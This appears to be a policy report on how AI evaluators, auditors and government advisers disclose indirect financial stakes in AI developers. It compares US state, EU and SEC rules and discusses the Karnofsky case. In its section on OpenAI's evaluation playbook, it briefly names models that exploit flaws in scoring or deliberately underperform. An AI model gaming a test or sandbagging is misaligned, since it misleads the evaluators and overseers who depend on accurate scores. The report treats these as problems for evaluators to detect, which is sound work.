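# Disclosing indirect financial stakes among AI evaluators, auditors and government advisers

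## How an evaluator or adviser can hold a stake in the developer being judged

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, increasingly let outsiders test those models or audit the company's safety practices. Governments take advice on AI from people who have often worked in the industry or invested in it. Some of these testers, auditors and advisers stand to gain or lose money depending on how the companies do. The conflict of interest is obvious when someone owns shares in the company, but much less so when the interest comes through an investment fund, a start-up incubator, a spouse, a donor or free computing. These indirect interests cause most of the difficulty in writing a disclosure rule.

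Suppose a company hires a tester to probe a new model before release. Some years ago the tester invested in a venture capital fund, which pools investors' money to buy stakes in young companies. The tester now owns 1% of the fund, and the fund owns 0.5% of the company. Because the tester has never bought shares in the company, they can honestly answer no on a form that asks only about shares. But if the company is worth $20 billion, the tester's part of the fund's stake is worth $1 million before the manager's fees. If a favourable report helped raise the company's value by 10%, the tester would gain $100,000 on paper.

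The developer is the company under examination, and the evaluator is the outside person or organisation that examines it. Evaluators include red-teamers, who attack a model to find its failures, often on short contracts. An evaluator has a direct stake if they hold the developer's shares, options or other securities in their own name. An indirect stake is an interest held through something else, such as a fund that owns shares in the developer. The look-through method measures an indirect stake by treating the evaluator as the owner of a proportionate slice of whatever the fund owns. The value of the stake is the evaluator's share of the fund, times the fund's share of the developer, times the developer's value.

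Each further layer of ownership reduces the stake by another factor. Suppose the tester owned 1% of a fund that owned 10% of a second fund, and the second fund owned the 0.5% of the developer. This nested stake, meaning one with at least two layers between holder and developer, would be worth $100,000 on the same valuation. Nesting also makes a stake harder to find, since the tester may know the first fund well without knowing what the second one owns.

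Organisations define direct and indirect stakes differently. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, defines "direct equity" to include a holding in any investment vehicle tied directly to one company's value, but excludes diversified exchange-traded funds, mutual funds and similar vehicles. Someone who held a developer's shares through a vehicle that owned nothing else would therefore have direct equity under Transluce's policy, but an indirect stake in the sense given above. A venture fund that holds twenty companies does not clearly fall inside or outside Transluce's definition.

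In-kind support is anything of value other than money, such as cloud credits, free access to a model, or tokens, the units by which developers bill for the use of their models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and what risks they pose, reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. Free tokens do not grow in value when the developer's share price rises, so they are not a stake. They can still create dependence, because the developer can stop supplying them.

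An organisation that evaluates AI can itself invest in AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and measures AI progress, states that it invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. A developer can also own part of an evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, a start-up that agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI from inside the company. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic still holds that stake or has any control over Goodfire. A third party can also own part of both the evaluator and the developer, as an incubator such as Y Combinator may when it takes shares in the companies it supports.

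An evaluator that owns no stake in a developer may still be funded by donors who hold large stakes. Transluce received 6% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), a blog post, Bak-Coleman argues that the pattern is general, with billionaires investing in AI companies and funding charities, the charities funding evaluators, and staff moving among all three. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs, but responds that the structure damages public trust whatever individuals do. This argument concerns the appearance of independence, and the post offers no case in which a donor's holdings changed a finding.

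### Who tests, who advises, and what they can influence

Outside testers include nonprofits such as METR and Transluce, start-ups such as Goodfire, and individual red-teamers whom developers hire on contract. Evaluators disagree about how they should be funded. METR relies mainly on donations, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as their counterparts in established industries do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators have a conflict of interest when the companies they test pay them or buy services from them.

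State institutes are a separate group of evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The institutes also shape how others work. AISI describes best-practice guidance that an international network of such bodies has prepared for users including third-party evaluators.

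Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it. An audit is more demanding, because a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sees outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's safety claims, add an independent method, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

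An evaluator's verdict can affect whether and when a model goes on sale, and it can also affect the developer's income. Dave and colleagues describe a market in which buyers cannot judge a model's abilities for themselves, so they rely on published scores. Their choices bring in revenue, and investors put capital behind the high scorers. This account explains why a shareholder might care about an evaluator's report. However, the paper simulates the effect and does not measure it in real markets, so rule-writers cannot use it to work out how much a good report is worth to a shareholder.

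Law and politics are giving these verdicts more weight. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also provides for third-party evaluation. In September 2026, six US companies signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists audits, internal controls and board oversight among its subjects. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

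Evaluators who work inside a company see much that they cannot publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, on November 16, 2026, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it needed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Because readers of such a report cannot check the reasoning and have to trust the evaluators, it matters more than usual whether the evaluators had a financial stake in the outcome.

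Government advisers work less directly with AI models than evaluators do, but they can affect more companies at once. An official who helps draft a safety requirement, an export rule or a purchasing policy may affect the business of every developer in the market, including rivals of the one in which the official holds a stake. Some advisers are permanent staff. Others are special government employees, who are temporary or part-time US federal officials. They normally serve at most 130 days a year and are subject to lighter ethics rules. An organization can also be both an evaluator and an adviser. METR, which evaluates AI models, has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the body that oversees general-purpose models for the EU.

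Money is only one threat to an evaluator's or adviser's independence. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators are attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. A financial disclosure form would not reveal political direction or shared beliefs, and a rule that tried to cover all such influences would soon become unworkable.

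### Who pays for the evaluations in system cards

Little was known about how much outside testing there is, or who funds it, until *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The study uses 75 public system cards for frontier models. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. The study links every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders.

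The study covers 519 evaluations, about seven per card. Developers ran roughly 353 of them (68%) on their own products. Outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, which the study calls a thin third-party layer. The same outside evaluators test models for more than one developer, and some developers fund evaluators that help test their models.

Outside evaluators get their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found this funding significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance. This may simply be because few funders have so far wanted to pay for this kind of work. But if one donor supports several evaluators and also owns part of a developer, failing to disclose that single holding hides a possible conflict of interest in many evaluations.

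The study can map only what evaluators and funders disclose, a limit stated in the paper. Developers also decide which evaluations to cite, so the 68% describes the published record and may differ considerably from the true share of testing done in-house. Counting evaluations also gives a brief check the same weight as a months-long investigation. For tracing indirect stakes, the largest gap is that the map links evaluations to evaluators and evaluators to funders, but goes no further. It would omit the tester's 1% of a venture fund and a donor's share portfolio.

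### Four responses to a stake

Disclosure is the mildest response. The tester reports the fund holding to an employer, the developer or the readers of the evaluation, and then continues the work. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory for auditors of frontier AI. Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers decide how much to trust the report, but the incentive remains, and a reader who learns of the $1 million still cannot tell whether it influenced the report.

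Under recusal, the tester keeps the financial stake but stays out of the evaluation. This addresses the incentive if someone else can do the evaluation and the tester also stays out of informal conversations about it. A large organisation can usually meet both conditions, but a team of five with one specialist in the relevant risk may not be able to.

Divestment means giving up the interest, normally by selling it. An investor can sell shares in a listed company in a day. A stake in a venture fund is harder to sell because the holder typically needs the manager's consent and a willing buyer, and may have to accept a poor price.

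The last possibility is a waiver, which is official permission to take part despite the interest. The usual grounds are that the interest is too small to matter or that the person's knowledge is too scarce to lose. Whether a waiver can be trusted depends on who grants it and whether outsiders can read the reasons. Waivers and recusals both require earlier disclosure to somebody, even if only in confidence, because nobody can excuse or work around an interest they don't know about.

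### Two legal models

Independence rules mostly forbid financial auditors from holding interests in their clients. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules bar an accounting firm, the staff closest to an audit and their immediate families from having any direct financial interest in the client, however small, or any indirect interest that is material, meaning large enough to matter. Disclosing a forbidden interest is not enough, and the auditor must give up either the interest or the audit. AI commentators often cite the collapse of the energy company Enron to support such strict rules, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* concludes from it that financial dependence undermines oversight. However, Enron's auditor depended on the client for fees, which the audit rules treat separately from investments.

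Senior US federal officials file public financial reports, and many others file confidential ones. A criminal statute bars an official from working on a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the finances of the official, a spouse, a minor child or certain others, including a prospective employer with whom the official is negotiating. Regulations exempt some interests, such as holdings in diversified mutual funds and small amounts of listed stock. An agency can grant a written waiver for other interests, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received one.

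Neither regime covers private AI evaluators as such, but the two would treat the tester's $1 million very differently. An auditor with that holding would first have to determine whether the indirect interest was material, which depends largely on the auditor's own wealth. If it was, the auditor would have to leave either the fund or the audit. A federal official would report the holding and stay out of matters that affected the developer, and would need an exemption or a waiver to work on them while keeping the investment. The audit model suits a profession with many qualified people and assets that are easy to sell. Frontier AI evaluation has few specialists, and much of the wealth around it is in private companies and venture funds, so a flat prohibition would harm the field more.

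## What current AI rules and standards say about evaluators' finances

Anyone drafting a disclosure rule for AI evaluators can borrow from several existing texts. Evaluators have written a standard for their own contracts. New York City regulates the auditors of hiring software, and from 2028 Illinois will require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The European Union has rules for evaluators of AI models and for auditors of online platforms. Most of these texts deal with fees or with shares an evaluator owns outright. They have much less on stakes held through a fund, free computing power, or who has invested in the evaluator.

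### Standards from the evaluators themselves

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, issued AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation. The forum recommends that developers and evaluators use these conditions when drafting contracts, so AEF-1 binds only those who adopt it. According to Dave and colleagues, it covers access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal, among other subjects. Brundage and colleagues write that it forbids such pay and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

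A ban on results-based pay closes the most obvious way for a developer to buy a good report, but it does not cover a tester whose venture fund owns part of the developer. That tester could comply with the ban by working for a flat fee and still profit from a favourable report through the fund.

The duty to disclose conflicts could cover the fund holding if the tester recognises it as a conflict. "Financial dependence" describes the holding poorly, because a person can profit from a developer without depending on it. The term better describes free tokens, so a rule needs to cover both financial interest and dependence.

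Brundage and colleagues also doubt that fixed pay is enough, since an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. They want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which auditors don't depend directly on the companies they audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend in their main text that individual auditors have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. A footnote narrows this to lead auditors, who should hold no direct equity in the developer and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit may keep their equity if they disclose it, because many experts hold such equity and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. A rule that copied only the main text would therefore exclude far more people than Brundage and colleagues intend.

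They describe indirect equity by example, as units in an exchange-traded fund that holds the developer's shares or a stake in another company that holds them. They suggest adapting existing guidance on auditors' investments and leave detailed standards for edge cases to further work. Until those standards exist, a lead auditor whose pension contains an index fund and one who owns 1% of a venture fund would both have to disclose an indirect conflict. Unless they also gave amounts, a reader could not tell the trivial holding from the $1 million one.

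Former employees of developers pose a particular difficulty because they often cannot sell shares in a private company at short notice. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, Brundage and colleagues would let them work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They recognise that a lead auditor with no shares could then serve as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. As one remedy, they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing makes the lead auditor answerable for the work, but the subcontractor still has a financial incentive.

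The proposals cover audit firms in less detail than individuals. Brundage and colleagues want firms to avoid material dependence on one client's fees and to keep consulting separate from auditing. They also recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and disclosure of "any financial or advisory ties". That phrase could cover a developer's investment in an audit firm, but they set no limit on who may own one. They want auditors to have enough computing power for their tests, but don't specify whether computing power given by the developer counts as a financial tie.

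Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know how few qualified people there are, but they would also benefit from a lenient exception. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise recommends that contracts cover conflicts of interest and suggests rotating evaluators to reduce their familiarity with the developer. Rotation helps with personal ties, but a new evaluator may own the same funds as the previous one.

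### New York City's ban on material indirect interests

New York City has a binding rule that covers AI auditors' indirect financial interests. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Under the city's implementing rules, an auditor is not independent if, at any point during the audit, they have a direct or material indirect financial interest in the tool's vendor or in an employer that seeks to use the tool. The rules also exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone employed by the vendor or the employer during the audit.

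The phrase comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rule for accountants, but the city did not define "material". If auditors follow accounting practice, a $1 million fund holding could disqualify a tester with savings of $2 million but not one with $100 million. Auditors decide for themselves whether their holdings are material. Outsiders cannot check that decision, because employers must publish a summary of the audit's data and results but do not have to publish anything about the auditor's finances.

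The ban also applies only during the audit, so an auditor could sell an interest the day before the audit began and buy it back the day after it ended. It covers the auditor's interest in the vendor but not the vendor's interest in the auditor, although a vendor that owned its auditor would struggle to meet the rules' general requirement of objective and impartial judgement. The rules do not mention free computing or investors common to both sides.

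The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and the record since then is poor. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found 18 published audits. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls under the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases.

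These figures cover employers' conduct, not whether any auditor held a forbidden interest. Complaints are unlikely to expose such an interest, because job applicants cannot see an auditor's investments.

### Illinois and interests that run both ways

Illinois has gone furthest among the states in regulating the finances of frontier AI auditors. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They require large developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins treats as a policy commitment and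 not a duty to hire an auditor.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the audit's results. The auditor's report must name everyone who worked on the audit, list any conflicts of interest they have, and describe how the auditor manages conflicts. The lead auditor must sign the report.

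The Act does not define "financial interest". If the term is read broadly, an audit firm whose reserves include an index fund could not audit any listed developer in that index. If it covers only shares held directly, a firm could invest its reserves in a venture fund that owned part of a developer and still audit that developer. The Act defines "affiliate" to include companies linked through intermediaries, but the ban on financial interests does not use that term, so it is unclear whether the ban covers shares in the developer's parent company.

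The law clearly allows auditors to accept ordinary fees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) overstates the law's requirements by saying that auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies. An auditor could earn its entire income from one developer and still comply. The law also seems to allow payment in cloud credits, provided the amount does not depend on the findings.

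The ban applies to the third party that the developer hires, which will usually be a firm. If the tester with the fund holding were the firm's employee, the ban would not cover the holding, because the firm itself would have no interest in the developer. The holding would belong in the report's list of staff conflicts if the firm judged it to be a conflict. Illinois thus bans the firm's stakes and requires its employees' conflicts to be published. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the lead auditor's own shares, which a complete rule would also need to address.

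The ban also applies to a developer's financial interest in its auditor, so it covers some of the evaluator's investors. If Anthropic still holds the stake it bought in Goodfire in 2025, it could not hire Goodfire for its Illinois audit. OpenAI could still hire Goodfire, even though a competitor would own part of its auditor. The ban would also not apply if an incubator held shares in both an auditor and a developer, since neither company would have an interest in the other.

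Another part of the Act could help trace such links. From 2027, a large frontier developer must file a statement with a state agency. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, and everyone who held such a stake in the owner or its predecessors during the previous five years. An auditor could compare these names with those of its own investors. But the list would omit a shareholder with 4.9% of a $20 billion developer, a stake worth $980 million, as well as the tester's fund with its 0.5%. For publicly traded companies the threshold is 50%, so a stock-market listing would remove most names. The agency must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the Act does not clearly require it to publish the owners' names.

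The developer publishes the audit report but may redact it to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. An auditor's investments do not obviously fit any of these grounds, though a developer might cite a privacy law. The developer must describe and justify redactions where it can do so safely.

Penalties also fall on the developer. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to obtain the required independent audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act sets no separate penalty for an auditor who conceals a stake. Developers therefore have reason to demand written assurances from their auditors, and rules elsewhere could require them.

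### California, other states and Congress

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate outside auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with registration by 2029. CIO Dive reports that the law includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A digest of the bill on CalMatters describes a ban on audits by anyone with a "financial, business, employment, or other interest" that one would reasonably expect to impair their independence or objectivity. Auditors also may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

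A 2025 version instead barred auditors from auditing any company in which they had a financial interest, subject to an exception, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis *AB 1405*. A flat ban is easy to apply once the interest is defined. The impairment test is more flexible and could cover free computing, a shared investor or a competitor's stake. But it relies on auditors to make the first judgement about their own impairment, and those who stand to gain most may be reluctant to recognise it.

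Unlike Illinois, California penalizes the auditor. According to the CalMatters digest, the state can investigate violations, remove auditors from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. For an auditor who depends on registration for work, removal could matter more than a fine on the client.

California's second law, SB 813, lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. Kalkar and colleagues report that applicants must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". The agency has until January 1, 2028 to act on selecting and regulating these organisations, with working groups to advise on standards and criteria, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The rules on these organisations' finances may therefore still be open to influence.

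Earlier drafts of SB 813 contain wording that a disclosure rule could use. One would have had the attorney general write conflict-of-interest rules for the private bodies that certified AI models. A June 2026 draft, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), made conflicts that impair independence and material misrepresentations in required disclosures grounds for suspending an auditor's registration. The misrepresentation ground is especially useful because a regulator can prove that a statement was false without having to prove that a stake influenced the audit.

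The committee's analysis also quotes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic proposed that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer and that the individual reviewers be free of "major conflicts of interest". The quoted passage does not define either term. Anthropic, itself a developer, proposed nearly the same test for evaluators that Illinois adopted.

Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would license evaluators that are independent of the AI industry as a whole. That test could disqualify a firm with a competitor among its shareholders, which the Illinois ban would not cover, or an organisation such as Epoch AI that keeps part of its reserves in AI stocks. Connecticut's pilot programme will approve up to five verification organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Passing could save a developer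 money in court, which gives an evaluator with a stake in that developer another reason to want it to pass.

In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the assessors. Kalkar and colleagues describe both proposals and list no terms on the assessors' own finances, but they give each only a few lines, so this is weak evidence that no such terms exist. Their comparison omits two other federal proposals, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, so a drafter would need to check those separately for terms on evaluators' interests.

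The discussion draft would also protect assessors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Someone harmed by an unsafe model might then be unable to sue an assessor who carelessly failed to report a fund holding, and the licensing body would have to catch the omission itself.

Illinois will let developers comply with a designated federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal audit requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. If Congress passed an audit law that allowed assessors to hold shares in developers, Illinois officials would have to decide whether it met that condition.

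### European rules on independence

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories agree to use qualified independent external evaluators alongside their own testing. They may skip external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator.

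The code treats independence as freedom from financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer, and from the developer's control over the conclusions. This wording covers in-kind support better than most American texts do, since an evaluator that could not operate without a developer's free tokens depends on that developer. It covers investments less well, because the tester with $1 million in a venture fund may have a good salary and other savings, and so not depend on the developer.

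The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to commission yearly independent audits. Cooley (2026) places the Illinois law in the same trend. Auditors under the Act must have no conflicts of interest with the platform or any legal person connected to it, and may not accept fees that depend on the result. They may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to do so for 12 months afterwards. They may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

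The Act also requires every audit report to include a declaration of interests, but does not specify what the declaration must cover. An auditor could reasonably list fund holdings, donated computing and shared investors, or omit all of them. The reference to connected legal persons is worth copying because it extends the test to parent companies and subsidiaries, which the Illinois ban does not clearly cover.

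### OpenAI's guidance on evaluations

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on May 29, 2026, does not mention equity, funding, payment of evaluators or conflicts of interest. Its guidance is about method. It recommends that evaluators state what claim they are testing, describe the system and the test set-up, and check for problems that could distort a score. These include test answers in the training data, broken tasks, and models that exploit flaws in the scoring or deliberately underperform.

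This matters mainly because OpenAI hopes the playbook will inform national and international standards for evaluation and reporting. If a standards body adopted the playbook's list of reporting items unchanged, the resulting reports would be detailed but would not say who had a financial stake in the result.

The playbook contains evidence that in-kind support can affect an evaluator's findings. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity evaluation in which Britain's AI Security Institute raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator given few free tokens could therefore report that a model is weaker, and apparently safer, than an evaluator given many would, even without intending to please the developer.

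OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many tokens they used and how much the computing cost. Naming whoever paid would take one more line and show readers whether the developer had controlled the size of the test.

### Where the gaps fall

A drafter could combine New York City's words on indirect interests with the two-way ban in Illinois and the European terms on dependence and connected companies. The drafter would still need new wording for investors common to both sides, since the existing texts cover them, if at all, only through broad terms such as "conflict of interest". In the table, "general wording" marks a stake that the text does not name but that such a term could cover. The AEF-1 row is based on descriptions by Brundage and colleagues and by Dave and colleagues, and the FRONTIER AI Act row on the summary by Kalkar and colleagues.

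| Text | Evaluator's direct stake | Evaluator's indirect stake | In-kind support | Developer's stake in the evaluator | Investor common to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | General wording; disclose conflicts | General wording; disclose conflicts | General wording; disclose dependence | General wording; disclose conflicts | General wording; disclose conflicts |
| Brundage and colleagues | Banned for lead auditors; others disclose | Lead auditors disclose; detailed rules left open | General wording | General wording | Not named |
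| New York City, Local Law 144 rules | Banned | Banned if material; "material" undefined | Not named | General wording | Not named |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Banned for the firm; staff conflicts published | Unclear; "financial interest" undefined | Not named; no pay tied to results | Banned | Not named |
| California, AB 1405 | Banned if likely to impair independence | General wording | General wording | General wording | General wording |
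| California, SB 813 | General wording | General wording | General wording | General wording | General wording |
| FRONTIER AI Act | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| EU code of practice | General wording | General wording | General wording; dependence | General wording; dependence | Not named |
| EU Digital Services Act | General wording; declare interests | General wording; declare interests | General wording; declare interests | General wording; declare interests | General wording; declare interests |
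| OpenAI's playbook | Not named | Not named | Not named; report computing cost | Not named | Not named |

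## Deciding which people and organisations must disclose

The Illinois law and the proposals by Brundage and colleagues deal mainly with the audit firm and its lead auditor. A drafter still has to decide whether to cover the evaluator's board, its other staff, contracted red-teamers, relatives and donors. Including each group closes a route by which a stake could affect a report, but it also obliges more people to search through their finances, including some who will never have seen the model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faced the same choice in financial auditing and settled it by asking who can influence the audit.

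### How the SEC decides whose investments count

Before 2001 the SEC treated shares held by an audit firm's partners, certain managers and their families as the firm's own. A partner's spouse therefore could not hold shares in a company that the firm audited, even through an employer's retirement plan, and even if the partner had no part in the audit. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* narrowed the rule, explaining that firms had spread to hundreds of cities and that more couples had two careers.

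The current text, in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, counts the interests of the firm itself and of four groups that it calls covered persons:

- the engagement team, meaning every partner and professional employee who takes part in the audit, and anyone they consult about technical or industry questions;
- the chain of command, meaning those who supervise the audit at every level up to the chief executive, those who assess the lead partner's performance or recommend the partner's pay, and those who oversee audit quality;
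- other partners and managers who provide ten or more hours of non-audit services to the client;
- all other partners in the office where the lead partner mainly works on the audit.

The SEC's rule covers people outside the engagement team because those who do no audit work can still affect the result. A superior can put pressure on the lead partner. Under auditing standards, the team should discuss certain matters with colleagues who sell the client other services. The SEC included partners in the same office because they were the most likely to discuss the substance of the audit with the team.

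The SEC's first draft went further, covering anyone who could influence a team member's pay and anyone the team consulted "formally or informally". After objections, the SEC narrowed the first group to people who assess the lead partner or recommend that partner's pay, and explained that consulting means a meaningful discussion about the audit. An AI rule needs the same limit on consulting, or it could cover a colleague who was only asked a passing question.

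Covered persons must give up a forbidden interest before they join the audit or advise on it. Selling it afterwards does not undo the breach, but the SEC does not treat the whole firm as compromised if the covered person did not know of the problem, corrected it promptly, and worked for a firm with adequate controls.

These definitions determine who must give up an investment or stay away from an audit. Disclosure is less burdensome, so a disclosure rule can reasonably cover a few groups that the SEC leaves out, as long as some of the information they disclose stays private.

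### The organisation, its board and its staff

The evaluation organisation should always disclose, because its name is on the report and it can usually list its investments from one set of accounts. The SEC's definition of an accounting firm includes the firm's parents, subsidiaries, and pension and investment plans. An equivalent rule for AI evaluators would cover the reserves that Epoch AI keeps partly in AI stocks. The main objection is the cost to small nonprofits, which an exemption for diversified funds would reduce.

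It is harder to decide whether board members should disclose. They can appoint or dismiss the chief executive, set the budget and sometimes delay a publication. The SEC's definition of "chain of command" runs up to the chief executive and does not name the board, although it could cover a director who oversees the quality of an audit. But nonprofit boards often recruit wealthy people from the technology industry, who may decline to serve if they must publish their portfolios, and many directors never see an evaluation before its release.

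As a compromise, directors could report stakes in developers confidentially to the organisation, which would publish a stake only if the director helped choose the lead evaluator, set the terms of the work or approve the report. A stricter model would reserve those decisions for directors with no stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes a similar arrangement, in which a trust that can elect most of the company's board is intended to have "financially disinterested trustees".

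The lead evaluator should have to disclose indirect financial stakes, because this person chooses the tests, interprets ambiguous results and signs the report. Each evaluation has only one lead evaluator, so the requirement adds little paperwork.

Whether other staff should disclose depends on how the organisation separates its work. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only researchers involved in a model's evaluation can generate and see its outputs, and colleagues refer to an unreleased model by a codename. An accountant or a researcher on another project has little chance to influence such an evaluation, so making them disclose would achieve little.

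However, METR designed these barriers to keep secrets, and they do not remove every form of influence. A research director who never sees the outputs may still decide whether the lead evaluator gets a pay rise. The SEC's chain-of-command category would include that director, and an AI rule should too. Copying the SEC's office category would be less sensible, because it excludes most partners in an accounting firm with hundreds of offices but would include every partner or equivalent in an evaluator with one office. It would be better to ask who took part in a substantive discussion of the evaluation.

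### Spouses and other relatives

The SEC treats the interests of a covered person's immediate family as the person's own. Immediate family means a spouse, a partner who lives as a spouse, and dependents (people the covered person mainly supports). Close family also includes parents, adult children and siblings. The SEC does not count these additional relatives' ordinary shareholdings, but it does consider whether they control the client, report owning more than 5% of its shares, or hold certain jobs there, such as president or finance director.

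The main reason to include spouses is that couples usually share the gains when a share price rises. But a spouse has not chosen a public role and may not want to reveal what their employer pays them. Adult relatives may refuse to answer, and a rule that punished the evaluator for this would be unfair.

Holden Karnofsky's work on AI safety standards is the best-known case involving a financial stake held by a family member. Karnofsky co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* describes as one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction. Later, as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, he wrote about developers' voluntary safety commitments. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder. She previously worked at OpenAI and held equity in both companies.

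Karnofsky publicly disclosed the marriage and his financial interest in both developers through his wife. He said she had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He also said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. One of his posts did not at first mention her equity, because he had expected readers to assume she owned a significant amount. He edited the post to say so, but declined to give a figure because he thought readers did not need one.

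Karnofsky drew the sharpest criticism when he moved towards national policy. One critic guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was reducing the conflict, for instance by selling equity. Karnofsky replied that the decision was his wife's and that she did not plan to sell all her shares, which carried important voting rights. He also argued that selling them would change little, because he was married to the company's president and could not claim to be impartial about it.

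He added that his new role gave him no authority over grants, and that he had publicly said he would pause AI development if it were up to him. He expected the policies he supported to lower the value of the equity, if they affected it at all. He accepted that not everyone would find this reassuring.

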